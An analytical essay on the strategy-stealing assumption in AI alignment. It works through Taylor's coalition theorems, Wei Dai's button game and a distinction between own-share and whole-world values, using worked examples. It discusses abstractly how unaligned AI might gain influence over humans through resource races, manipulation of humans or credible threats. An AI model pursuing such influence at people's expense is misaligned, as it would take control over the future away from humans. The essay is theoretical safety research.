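# Values about the whole world and the limits of keeping one's share

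## What strategy-stealing promises

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy one group can use to gain influence over the long-run future, a competing group of equal size with different values has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If this is right, no group falls behind merely because of what it wants, and each can hope to keep roughly its initial share of the world's resources. The assumption comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers there use it to think about how humans would fare alongside AI systems with goals of their own.

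The name comes from an older argument in game theory. In some two-player games, an extra move never hurts and both players have the same moves open to them. The second player in such a game can't have a guaranteed way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same plan, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't require either player to spy on the other. The assumption about the future borrows only the idea of symmetry, that what one side can do, the other side can do too.

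A secure share is very valuable to people whose aims concern what happens with their own resources. But someone may want there to be no suffering anywhere, or want a wilderness to stay untouched, and other groups can defeat either wish using only their own resources. Whether strategy-stealing helps people with such aims depends on what it promises.

### One per cent against ninety-nine

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, starts from a world in which unaligned AI (AI whose goals humans do not share) controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation, to things humans like, but the AI could be better at growing its share. Christiano responds with an argument from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, which divides the humans into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI.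 If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and the humans together end up with 99%.

The influence in question is *flexible*, meaning resources or power that can serve many different goals, so the holder can decide later how to use them. Money, energy and computing hardware are obvious examples. Flexibility matters because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run and may need a long time to find out, while an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example of an alien goal, can start pursuing that goal at once. If the best plans for the future only worked for agents with a fixed goal, humans would have to choose one in a hurry or fall behind. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, they can gather general-purpose resources as fast as the AI does and decide later what to use them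 for.

Christiano concedes that he has only rough reasons for believing this, not a clean argument. He thinks the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and on how much weight each set of preferences carries. People today can do little about what is possible. Settling space faster would bring in more resources, but present decisions shift the timetable by decades, which is little compared with the millions of millennia that astronomical events take. So, extinction aside, people can mainly change the weights, and at present preferences carry weight largely because the people who hold them control resources. Gathering resources is easy to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned AI does and send the proceeds to different owners.

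Other strategies are harder to copy. If a parliament's obscure rules happen to favour one set of values, people with other values cannot exploit those rules, and need the option of setting up a different parliament. Similarly, if some people prefer to work with those who share their values, others can do the same to equal effect only if their own values are at least as common. Christiano concludes that a majority can steal a minority's strategies, but not the reverse.

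In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a persistent critic of the assumption, noted that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan that the aligned AI cannot observe or understand. Christiano replied that he imagines the aligned AI running whatever procedure its rival used to find a plan, but searching for one that helps with a wide range of long-term goals, rather than watching the rival and imitating it. He says the assumption is that the rival's plans can be translated into plans of this more general kind. Wei Dai still doubted that an aligned AI could keep up if it left the long-term planning to its human users, and later compared the problem to chess. A person playing against a superhuman program may see that it is taking the better squares, but can use that knowledge only by handing every decision to a program of their own that plays directly to win.

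Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, gives a plainer version, in which a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, competes with a paperclip maximizer. Both do the same things, fighting or coordinating as the situation requires, until the very end, when the utilitarian builds something good and the maximizer builds paperclips.

### Taylor's two theorems

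Taylor formalized the symmetry argument using what she calls a unit-sum game, which has n players and some unknown fact about the environment, X. Each player i picks an action Aᵢ from the same set of options and receives a share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ). No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. Subtracting 1/n from every share gives an equivalent zero-sum game. The game is symmetric if, whenever players trade actions, they also trade shares. A coalition is a set of players with a joint policy, which may be random, and Taylor asks what expected share a coalition can secure whatever X turns out to be.

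Theorem 2 underlies Christiano's case. It applies to a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. Given the policies of all the other players, the coalition has a policy that brings it an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k for every value of X. For Christiano's figures k is 100, so if there were 1,000 players, the AI would control 10 and the humans 990.

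1. The AI has some policy π, a rule for choosing the actions of its ten players.
2. The humans divide into 99 teams of ten. Each team draws its ten actions from π, independently of the other teams.
3. There are now 100 teams of equal size that all follow the same rule. Exchanging any two of them would change nothing, so by the symmetry of the game all 100 have the same expected share, whatever X is.
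4. The shares add up to 1. Each team therefore expects 1/100, which leaves the AI with 1/100 and the humans with 99/100.

The humans may have a few players left over after forming their 99 teams. Whatever those players do, their shares cannot be negative, so they cannot increase what remains for the 100 teams, and the AI's expected share is still at most 1/100.

The humans don't need a good theory about X, because if the AI has made a shrewd bet on some unknown fact, 99 human teams make the same bet. They also don't need to coordinate secretly on a large scale. This helps them, since a small coalition can presumably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Members of a team of ten only have to coordinate among themselves, as the AI's ten players do. But the humans do have to know π and be able to follow it. One difficulty, which Taylor points out, is that in the real world the right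 way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as where one is, so an "action" in the model has to stand for a way of turning one's circumstances into a plan. She leaves open how to infer that method from a rival's behaviour so that somebody else can use it.

In Theorem 1, for any number of players n and any ε above zero, Taylor constructs a symmetric unit-sum game in which every majority coalition can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε, leaving the minority at most ε. Each player names one of k actions, with k at least 1/ε, and the players who named the most popular action split everything evenly. A majority coalition picks an action at random and has all its members name it. An outsider guesses that action with probability 1/k and then receives at most 2/n. There are at most n/2 outsiders, so together they expect no more than 1/k. With 100 players and 1,000 actions, a coalition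 of 51 can hold the other 49 to a combined expected share of less than a thousandth.

The game is contrived, since it depends entirely on a password that the majority can share and the minority can't, and it doesn't predict how majorities behave. But it rules out any general theorem that a group with 49% of the players, let alone 5%, can secure a proportional share or even a non-negligible one. Such a group can still reason that it is as good at gathering resources as any other group of its size. This gives it reason for hope as long as nobody assembles a majority against it, but that is a much weaker assurance than Theorem 2 gives the 99% coalition.

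Even majorities get no more than Theorem 2 states. A coalition of 60% may be unable to secure 60%, because although some of its members can copy the minority, the rest may not be able to look after themselves. A reply to Taylor's result showed this with a game in which five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less common colour win, and every loser pays 1, which the winners divide equally. Two players form a pair, with one choosing red and the other blue. The other three also form a coalition, and may even see the pair's choices before making their own.

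| The three choose | Result for the pair | Result for the three |
|---|---|---|
| all the same colour | +3 | −3 |
| two of one colour, one of the other | +½ | −½ |

The majority loses either way. Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by five turns this into a symmetric unit-sum game in which the three, with 60% of the players, can get at most 50%. That is exactly what Theorem 2, with k = 2, guarantees a 60% coalition. The same construction with more players and more colours brings other majorities down to exactly their guaranteed share, and coalitions just short of two-thirds still get only half. The loss comes from the members left over once the majority has formed as many copies of the minority as it can. Christiano's example is a favourable one because, against an opponent with 1%, few members are left over and the loss is negligible. A coalition with a bare majority can lose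 more.

### Whether the whole stays fixed

Both theorems concern games in which the total is constant. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai (2026) objects that the world, and technological races in particular, are clearly not like that. He gives a small game with a risky button in which the more cautious player does best to surrender. Another participant in the discussion complains that people often cite the strategy-stealing assumption as if it were a theorem, though Christiano himself stated it hesitantly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies that once people have solved alignment almost completely, the situation is mostly unit-sum for those who care about the very long run. His reason is that they care mainly about long-run resources, and the amount of these is nearly fixed, apart from a few exceptions such as vacuum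 decay (a physical catastrophe that would destroy everything in its path).

Part of the disagreement is about whether a race to settle space would waste much of what the racers are competing for. It could if settlers can burn resources to claim more territory. In a toy model by Wei Dai, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, which they divide in proportion to the resources each spends. If A spends c_A and B spends c_B, A ends up with (0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B). In equilibrium, each spends 0.25, half of what it owns, and finishes with 0.75, whereas each would have had 1 if they had divided the second galaxy peacefully. Greenblatt thinks it more likely that a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources is enough to send out vast numbers of probes at almost the highest possible speed, so that spending more gains little, though he says he has not looked into it seriously.

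In the toy model, though, the race destroys a quarter of the total and leaves each player's share at half. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of negative-sum competition from competition that puts particular values at a disadvantage. In the first, everybody loses compared with some available alternative, so everybody has a reason to coordinate. The strategy-stealing assumption fails in the second, which might occur if the rivals were "locusts" who want only to grow and consume. Threats are a bigger problem for the assumption than waste. An agent that can credibly threaten mutual destruction may win a larger share, and an agent that cares about the world cannot easily copy the threat.

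### Christiano's list of failures

Christiano himself lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Humans may be unable to build capable AI that pursues their goals, which he considers the most important (1). Values drift between generations, so a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no clear way to act on them (2). Institutions may serve some values better than others, for instance by favouring short-term metrics (3). Humans are fragile, and an engineered plague that threatens them does no harm to an AI designed to make paperclips (4). A rival can manipulate humans and so corrupt any AI that takes its goals from them (5), and some ideologies may be easier to spread than others (6). The outcome of bargaining may depend on what the parties value (7). Reckless agents can take risks that cautious ones cannot copy (8). Agents with simple, explicit goals may find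 it easier to join forces (9). Many civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, which makes the best strategy hard to work out, though Christiano sees no particular reason why this should break the assumption (10). Finally, people want things besides long-run influence. If an AI devotes all its resources to gaining that influence and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI's share could grow from 1% to about 10% (11).

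A related failure can occur within one person's values. Evan Hubinger's *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020) proposes a test for AI training methods, based on how strongly the resulting system optimizes for different goals. If the system does as well at a goal as a device that picks at random from the best fraction q of all possible actions, its optimization power for that goal is −log₂ q bits. Matching a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of actions, for example, counts as ten bits. A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if this number varies little across the goals people might give the system. Hubinger's example of incompatibility is an AI that faithfully serves Google's chief executive but is far better at making Google money than at putting the world in a good state. The executive might give it more and more resources for the measurable goal of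 making money, at the expense of his other values.

The seventh failure, which Christiano calls "value-sensitive bargaining", bears most directly on values about the whole world. He doubts that powerful agents will each take a slice of the universe and make independent decisions about it. They may trade or fight, and they may have what he calls "meddling preferences", where one agent cares what another does with its own slice. His example, however, is a threat. Agents with value X make up 99% of the world, and the 1% with value Y threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The X-agents cannot copy this strategy. Christiano has no strong view about how serious this failure is, but says he could imagine it being "a big deal".

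Threats and meddling preferences are rather different problems, though, and it is a little odd to group them together. A successful threat changes how much each party gets. But someone with meddling preferences can end up badly off even if nobody makes a threat and everyone gets exactly the share that strategy-stealing predicts.

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were while they study how it fails. He adds that a large majority doesn't need to rely on it, because it can stop a minority from doing something bad. Of the 23 readers who put a probability on the good-enough claim in a poll attached to the post, 18 put it below 50%, and the median was 28%.

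Even if the strategy-stealing assumption holds perfectly, a group that keeps its share of influence may not get the outcome it wants. In the comments, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether the assumption means only that humans can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, or also that the universe and human values are such that this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Taylor's theorems concern only influence. They bound an expected sum of the shares sᵢ, and the mathematics doesn't include what the players want. A guaranteed 99% of the universe satisfies the bound, and so does a 99% chance of all of it with a 1% chance of nothing. To conclude that a group with 99% of the resources gets 99% of what it could have hoped for, we must also assume that the value it places on the outcome is proportional to its own share and depends on nothing else. That may be nearly true of someone who wants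 flourishing cities on their own planets, but it isn't true of someone who wants there to be no torture on anybody's planets, because they also care about what happens outside their share.

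## Values about the whole world, and why a share cannot secure them

Wanting flourishing cities on one's own planets is a value that depends only on those planets, while wanting no torture on anyone's planets is a value that depends on all of them. Some notation makes this difference precise.

We can divide everything that anyone will ever control into n regions and let xᵢ stand for all that happens in region i, including who lives there and how their lives go. A complete outcome is the list (x₁, …, xₙ). Suppose a group controls region 1, which can be any size. The group has an *own-share value* if the value it assigns to an outcome depends only on x₁, written f(x₁). It has a *global-state value* if the value it assigns depends on the whole list, written V(x₁, …, xₙ), so that the outcome's value can change while region 1 stays the same.

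One person can hold both kinds of values. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a paper from Forethought, which researches how the transition to advanced AI could go, gives the hypothetical example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, or with something that everyone values wherever it exists, such as civilisations of happy people. Every owner values the happy civilisations in other people's galaxies, but places almost no value on other people's simulations of themselves.

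Some values cover the whole world but behave in practice like values about one's own share. The paperclip maximizer in Carlsmith's version of strategy-stealing presumably wants paperclips everywhere. But its rivals have no reason to make paperclips, so whatever they do with their regions adds about zero by its standards, and only its own share makes a difference to it. This may be part of why the strategy-stealing assumption seems so natural when the example is about paperclips.

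### Kinds of global-state value

An *additive value* scores each region separately and sums the scores: V = v(x₁) + … + v(xₙ). Classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, is the standard example. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on what would make the long-run future good, calls such views separable because each parcel of resources contributes to the total independently of the others. A region's distance from us doesn't affect its score. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* points out that most versions of consequentialism (theories that judge acts by their outcomes) treat suffering as bad wherever and whenever it happens, and that this should hold even for worlds too far away for us ever to hear from.

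With an *all-or-nothing value*, V is 1 if some condition holds in every region and 0 otherwise. The condition might be "no suffering anywhere" or "nobody touches the wilderness". *Better Futures* mentions environmentalist and suffering-focused perspectives that come close to this. From such a perspective, widespread settlement of other star systems might be a catastrophe however people divide them up, and the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as an "eternal nature preserve". This is a little less strict than an all-or-nothing value, under which a single settled planet would make V 0.

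Other people want something to exist at least once. They may want a species, a language or a record of human history to survive, no matter where. For them, V is 1 if the condition holds in at least one region. This is far easier to achieve than the all-or-nothing case, since one cooperative region is enough.

Finally, a value may concern the pattern that regions make together, as diversity does. Forethought describes a future made up almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If diversity matters, that future may lose almost all its value, even though nothing is wrong with any single life in it. How much another such life adds depends on how many there already are, so no method of scoring regions one at a time can give the right total. Equality works the same way, because the effect of a region's wellbeing on equality depends on the level of wellbeing everywhere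 else.

### What a perfect wall would change

A factory upstream that poisons a group's water harms the group even if the group cares only about its own land. Economists call this a spillover. The factory changes x₁, which lowers f(x₁). If the group instead has a global-state value, a neighbour's actions may lower V without changing x₁.

If a perfect wall around region 1 let nothing through in either direction, not even news, no one would have grounds to complain about spillovers. But someone who wants there to be no suffering anywhere would have as much to object to as before, even if they never found out about it. The distinction between spillovers and values about the whole world matters because strategy-stealing can, at least in principle, help with spillovers, since one group can copy another's filters, shields and armies.

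The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) uses a thought experiment called the Divided World to find out why people object to inequality. In this world, two groups don't know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one possible state, half the people are at 100 on a scale of wellbeing and half are at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The unequal state has the higher average, 150, but some people will still think it is worse. They can't object that inequality causes envy or gives the rich power over the poor, because the two groups never meet. They have to say that inequality is bad in itself, a view Parfit calls telic egalitarianism.

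Not every egalitarian has a global-state value in this sense. Those whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians object to injustice, and so to how somebody brought the inequality about. Two peoples who have never heard of each other can hardly be treating each other unjustly, so a deontic egalitarian may see nothing wrong in the Divided World. The telic view has a much wider scope, which Parfit thinks naturally includes everyone who ever lives. It would then be bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now, and no share of the future's resources can improve those hunter-gatherers' lives.

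### A group with 30% of the universe

Suppose a group holds 30% of all resources and uses them well, which it values at +1 per unit, where one unit is the whole universe. Other groups leave 65% of the universe in a neutral state, worth 0, and fill the remaining 5% with suffering. Nobody has cheated the group or taken anything from it, so strategy-stealing has worked as intended. How well the group has done depends on which kind of value it has.

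| The group's value | Result |
|---|---|
| Own-share | +0.30 |
| Additive, suffering counts −1 per unit | 0.30 − 0.05 = +0.25 |
| Additive, suffering counts −10 per unit | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| No suffering anywhere | fails |
| Flourishing somewhere | succeeds |
| Average wellbeing minus inequality (explained below) | −0.265 |

For the additive value, whether the total is positive or negative depends on the weight of suffering. The total reaches zero when suffering counts −6 per unit, and beyond that the group would think an empty universe better than the one it lives in. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons why bad things might weigh more heavily than good ones, so a weight of −10 may be less extreme than it looks. Some moral views give suffering extra weight. Others cap how much good things can add but put no real limit on how much bad things can take away.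 And even for someone who weighs the two equally, a given amount of matter and energy might be able to produce much more misery than happiness.

"No suffering anywhere" fails, and it would still fail if the suffering were confined to a single planet instead of 5% of the world. A larger share doesn't help unless it includes the places where the suffering is. If the group doubled its share to 60% by acquiring neutral regions, the additive total, with suffering weighted at −10, would rise from −0.20 to +0.10, but the all-or-nothing value would remain at zero.

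The equality figure assumes that equal numbers of people live on every unit, at level +1 in the group's region, 0 in the neutral regions and −1 where there is suffering. It is the average level, 0.25, minus the average gap between two people picked at random, 0.515, which gives −0.265. If the group lets its own region decline to neutral, the average level falls to −0.05, but the average gap falls to 0.095, so the result rises to −0.145. By this measure, the group improves the world by making its own people worse off. Anyone who gives inequality less than about 71% of the weight used here, as many egalitarians would, will disagree. But Forethought notes that, in general, something can be good locally and bad overall if it makes people who are already well off even better off. Someone with such a value can't assume that flourishing in their own region makes the world better.

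Some values fall between additive and all-or-nothing. *Better Futures* considers views on which good things add up only to some limit, and the good and the bad are totaled separately before being combined. Suppose that one flourishing solar system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and that the view treats bad things symmetrically. If humanity settles all of the roughly 10²² stars it could ever reach and puts one part in 10²² to bad use, that one solar system's worth of bad things is enough to get halfway to the lower limit. Even if the good things reach their limit, the total is no more than half of what was possible. In the 30% example, the suffering would fill the equivalent of 5 × 10²⁰ solar systems. Good and bad would both be at their limits, and the total would be about zero. If there is no lower limit, the total would be far below zero.

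### The argument by premises

The general argument behind these figures has three premises.

1. Copying other groups' strategies preserves, at most, a group's share of influence.
2. A global-state value depends on what happens in regions outside that share.
3. The share does not settle what happens in those regions.

It follows that keeping the share does not secure the value.

In premise 1, "at most" refers to what copying can guarantee. A group may do better through luck or skill, and if it got the whole universe it could satisfy any of the values above, but copying would not be the reason. Taylor's guarantee in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* is no stronger, even for a large majority.

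The guarantee covers only *expected* shares, and a group has an expected share of 30% whether it is certain to control 30% or has a 30% chance of controlling everything. With the additive value, the group should be indifferent between the two, provided that the others would use their regions in the same proportions either way. At −10 per unit, both come to −0.20. But a group that wants no suffering anywhere has a 30% chance of success with the gamble and no chance with the certain share. So the expected share doesn't determine how well such a group does, even if it ends up with exactly what symmetry predicts.

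Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, but it has an exception. A value that needs only one instance somewhere stops depending on other regions once the group creates that instance at home. If a group wants a species to survive and has a secure planet to keep it on, it doesn't matter what anyone else does. The argument therefore applies to additive, all-or-nothing and pattern values, but not to values that need only one instance. It also doesn't apply to some forms of diversity. Someone who just wants as many different ways of life as possible to exist can host many of them on their own planets, though they can't stop others from filling the rest of the universe with copies of one.

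### Spending influence in other people's regions

Premise 3 looks more vulnerable, because the influence that strategy-stealing preserves is flexible. A group with 30% of all resources can spend them outside its own regions. It could try to persuade the people responsible for the suffering, pay them to stop, or take their regions by force.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a share can't have any effect outside its own borders. But the group's opponents also have flexible influence and can use it to resist. If the strategy-stealing assumption is true, it protects them as well. Carlsmith remarks that sadists won't necessarily have a competitive advantage over other groups, but they can cause suffering without one. If every group keeps its share, a group that wants suffering keeps its share too, and can go on using it to cause suffering.

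Whether 30 units of influence can overcome 5 also depends on the technology of attack and defence. Forethought notes that solar systems may be defence-dominant, meaning much easier to hold than to capture. Carlsmith says people keep telling him confidently that war in space will favour defence, which seems to surprise him. If they are right, the group's 30% is very safe, but the 5% is just as safe from the group. Defence dominance would therefore be very good for people with own-share values and bad for people who want to change what happens elsewhere.

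A share can give its holder some influence over other regions, but how much depends on how determined those regions' owners are, how strong their defences are and what they would accept in exchange. Two groups with 30% each could face completely different conditions.

### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Christiano's closing remark about large majorities suggests another route. In the 30% example, the group and the owners of the neutral regions together hold 95% of everything. If they act together against the remaining 5%, they can probably end the suffering, unless defence is far easier than attack.

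This seems right, and it is the best answer for someone with a universal value, who wants the same thing in every region. But in this case the majority's agreement secures the value. If the majority happens to share its view, a group gets what it wants even with 2% of the universe. Without that agreement, even 49% may not be enough. The owners of the neutral regions have shown only that they don't wish to cause suffering themselves. They may not be willing to fight a war over it, or even to pay for inspections.

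How complete the enforcement is also matters. If the majority eliminates 99% of the suffering, the additive total with suffering valued at −10 rises from −0.20 to +0.295, which is almost the most the group could get when the other regions are neutral, but the strict all-or-nothing value stays at zero. Even an overwhelming majority may be unable to act, like the 99% in Christiano's example of a threat, if the minority can carry out the threat first.

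Majorities can also use this power in ways that people with global-state values would regret. Forethought observes that under majority rule, the majority could ban things that it has little interest in but that a minority values highly. A group that expects to be in the minority has to weigh the chance that others will enforce its values against the chance that they will suppress them.

### What an additive value gets from its own share

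Someone with an additive value still gets a great deal from their own share, so the argument can also seem to prove too little. When suffering counts −1 per unit, events elsewhere reduce the group's total only from 0.30 to 0.25. Even at −10 per unit, the share is well worth having, because the group's good use of it raises the total from −0.50 to −0.20.

For this kind of value, a share secures only a contribution to the total. If the group has secured 30%, and suffering counts as −10 per unit, the total can be anywhere from +1.00, if everyone else's regions flourish too, to −6.70, if they are all full of suffering. People can reasonably treat an additive value as if it concerned only their own share if they expect other groups' regions to be roughly neutral, but not if they expect even a few per cent of suffering and weigh it heavily.

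Suppose the group could end all the suffering by surrendering its entire 30%, which would then lie unused. The total would rise from −0.20 to 0, so by its own standards the group should accept. A group with an own-share value would lose everything it cares about by accepting.

### Constant shares, changing utilities

Even if the resources are fixed, the contest need not be constant-sum, which would mean that one side's loss is always the other side's gain. Let A be the group with 30%, with an additive value that counts suffering at −10. Let B hold the other 70% and care only about how much it owns, at 1 per unit. Utility here is a number for how much a player values an outcome.

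| B's choice | Shares (A, B) | Utilities (A, B) | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all of its region neutral | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Fill 0.05 with suffering | 0.30, 0.70 | −0.20, 0.70 | 0.50 |

Between the two rows, A loses utility and B gains none, even though the shares stay the same. No rescaling can therefore make the sum of their utilities constant. Taylor's symmetry argument works for shares but has no counterpart for utilities like A's.

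Wei Dai's button game shows a further problem. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and both may lose. In this game, a player loses because it cares about what happens when the other wins.

| Outcome | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a risky button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, with a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk that both lose.

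If A passes, B will press, because pressing gives B an expected utility of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, while passing gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering gives 0. A can foresee this, so it expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing. Pressing first would give A an expected 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and surrendering would give it 2 for certain. A therefore surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button.

A would have done even better if both had passed, with an expected utility of 2.5, but B has no reason to pass. A could copy B's strategy by pressing the button, and its chance of winning would be as good as B's. A doesn't do so because, by its values, a 40% risk of ruin is worse than letting B win.

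A loses this game because it cares about how B's victory turns out and because the prize can be destroyed. Changing either condition reverses the result. If A put no value on B's winning, surrender would be worth 0 to A and it would press, with a 60% chance of victory. If A's utilities stayed the same but there were no chance of disaster, so that the other player won whenever a press failed, A would expect 2.6 from pressing, 2.4 from passing and 2 from surrendering, and it would again press. Where both conditions hold, premise 1 is too strong, since a group with a global-state value may not even keep its share.

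### Whether the future is close to unit-sum

Wei Dai attributes this result to the game not being unit-sum. Greenblatt thinks the real contest is mostly unit-sum, at least for people who mainly want long-run resources. But he grants that a group can't steal strategies effectively without aligned AI, and that even with it, people might have to protect themselves in unpleasant ways, such as living in a sealed bunker and limiting their exposure to other people's ideas.

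Wei Dai was not persuaded. He thinks the possibility of a destructive war stops the contest from being unit-sum, even if nobody fights one. He also suggests that black holes might let a civilisation get more than twice the value from twice the mass. The total value would then depend on how people divide the mass, even if the total mass stayed fixed. When Greenblatt suggested that negotiation could prevent most of the waste from a race for unclaimed galaxies, Wei Dai answered that easy negotiation doesn't make strategy-stealing work. In the button game, the more cautious player loses even though the players waste nothing and nobody takes a risk.

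Another participant thought Wei Dai was making too much of this. By the participant's count, only two of Christiano's eleven failures come from violations of the unit-sum condition. In their experience, people who invoke strategy-stealing use it to look for specific reasons it might fail, and then try to estimate how much each one matters, rather than assuming that it holds.

That seems a sensible way to treat global-state values too. Greenblatt's reply is strongest for people who get nearly all their value from resources they control themselves. It may be a good approximation for a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer, because the maximizer's regions are worth about zero to the utilitarian however many paperclips they contain. The approximation would fail if the maximizer ran its factories with minds that suffer, even though its share of the universe would be the same.

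## Values that grow with resources and values that are soon satisfied

The group with 30% of the universe gained as much from its last unit of resources as from its first. For many other wishes, further resources soon add less. Someone who wants a comfortable life for their family would gain little from owning a thousand galaxies instead of one. So the value a group gets from keeping its share also depends on how quickly further resources stop mattering to it.

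### What 1%, 10% and 50% are worth

Let s be the share of all usable resources that a group controls and u(s) the value it gets from them, ignoring for now what happens elsewhere. A value is *linear* if each further unit of resources adds as much as the one before, so that u(s) = s. It is *diminishing* if each further unit adds less, as with u(s) = √s. It is *bounded* if it has a ceiling that no amount of resources can exceed, as with u(s) = s/(s + k), which has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of it at s = k. It is *satiable* if a small amount of resources almost fully satisfies it, as with u(s) = min(1, s/t), where t is a tiny share and anything beyond it adds nothing.

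The table shows what three shares are worth, as a fraction of what the group would get from owning everything.

| Kind of value | Formula | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | s | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Diminishing (square root) | √s | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Diminishing (logarithm, counting 10²² solar systems) | log(1 + 10²²s) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Bounded, halfway at a tenth of the universe | s/(s + 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
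| Bounded, halfway at 100 universes | s/(s + 100) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Satiable, full at 0.01% | min(1, s/0.0001) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Values with diminishing returns can differ widely in how much a small share is worth. A 1% share is worth a tenth as much as everything under the square-root formula and more than nine-tenths as much under the logarithmic one. A value with a ceiling isn't necessarily satisfied soon. If it takes 100 universes to get halfway to the ceiling, the curve is practically straight over the range of a single universe, and the results match those for a linear value.

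Suppose strategy-stealing works and a group keeps its 1%. If its own-share value is satiable, the group has practically everything it could want, and conquering the other 99% would add nothing, but if that value is linear, the group gets a hundredth of what it could have had.

Strategy-stealing protects only the satiable group's expected share, which could take the form of a small chance of owning everything. To this group, a secure 1% is worth 1 and a 1% chance of owning everything is worth 0.01, so it should be eager to trade that chance for a small, certain share.

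Wishes that are soon satisfied take few resources to meet. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a future shared between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. If the digital minds received 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%, a utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, since total wealth would be many orders of magnitude greater than today's.

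### How much a value needs, and where

People with own-share values that need few resources will be fine, but for people with global-state values, it also matters where somebody has to spend the resources.

Suppose the owner of any region can keep it free of suffering by using one part in 100,000 of the region's resources for more careful design and inspection. Ending suffering everywhere would then take 0.001% of the universe's resources, and a group with 99% owns 99,000 times that amount. But the group doesn't control the remaining 1%, so if its owner refuses to cooperate and the group can neither persuade nor force them, there will still be suffering somewhere.

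By contrast, someone who wants as many copies of themselves as possible has a use for every star they can get, but doesn't need control over anyone else's stars.

| | Own-share value | Global-state value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | As many copies of oneself as possible, on one's own planets | As much happiness as possible, wherever it occurs |
| Satiable | A long, comfortable life for one's family | No suffering anywhere; a species surviving somewhere |

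A 1% share gives the owner of the copies 1% of the maximum, while it gives the family nearly everything it wants. The person who wants happiness everywhere can use a 1% share to contribute 1% of the possible total, but other people's regions may add to that or subtract from it.

Some values about the whole world can be fully satisfied, but whether keeping one's share is enough to satisfy them depends on the value. Shulman and Bostrom mention that somebody could design a digital mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. This preference is about the whole world, yet the mind would have what it wants without owning anything. A preference that there be no suffering anywhere may also need few resources, but a single uncooperative owner can keep it from being satisfied.

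### Easygoing and fussy views

A main question in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, is whether typical moral views are closer to the linear or the satiable pattern. On their scale, human extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. They set the values in between by comparing futures with gambles. For example, if someone thinks a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

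A view is *easygoing* if a wide range of futures would be mostly great by its standards. It is *fussy* if mostly-great futures would be very unlikely (below 1%, say) unless people tried much harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. One test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all free and wonderfully happy, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, acknowledges a strong intuition in favour of a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but concludes that this intuition is mistaken because most plausible views are fussy.

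Linear views are hard to satisfy partly because of scale. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. How the resources are used also matters. Forethought expects the value produced per unit of resources to follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few uses are far better than almost all the rest. If so, a civilisation could spread across every reachable galaxy and still miss most of the achievable value by building something merely good. The essay sets aside superlinear views, on which each further unit of resources adds more value than the last. Someone with such a view would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster.

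A view that puts a ceiling on value probably isn't easygoing if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is enormous, perhaps infinite, and probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can move the total only a tiny distance along the curve. Over that distance the curve is nearly straight, as in the row for 100 universes in the first table.

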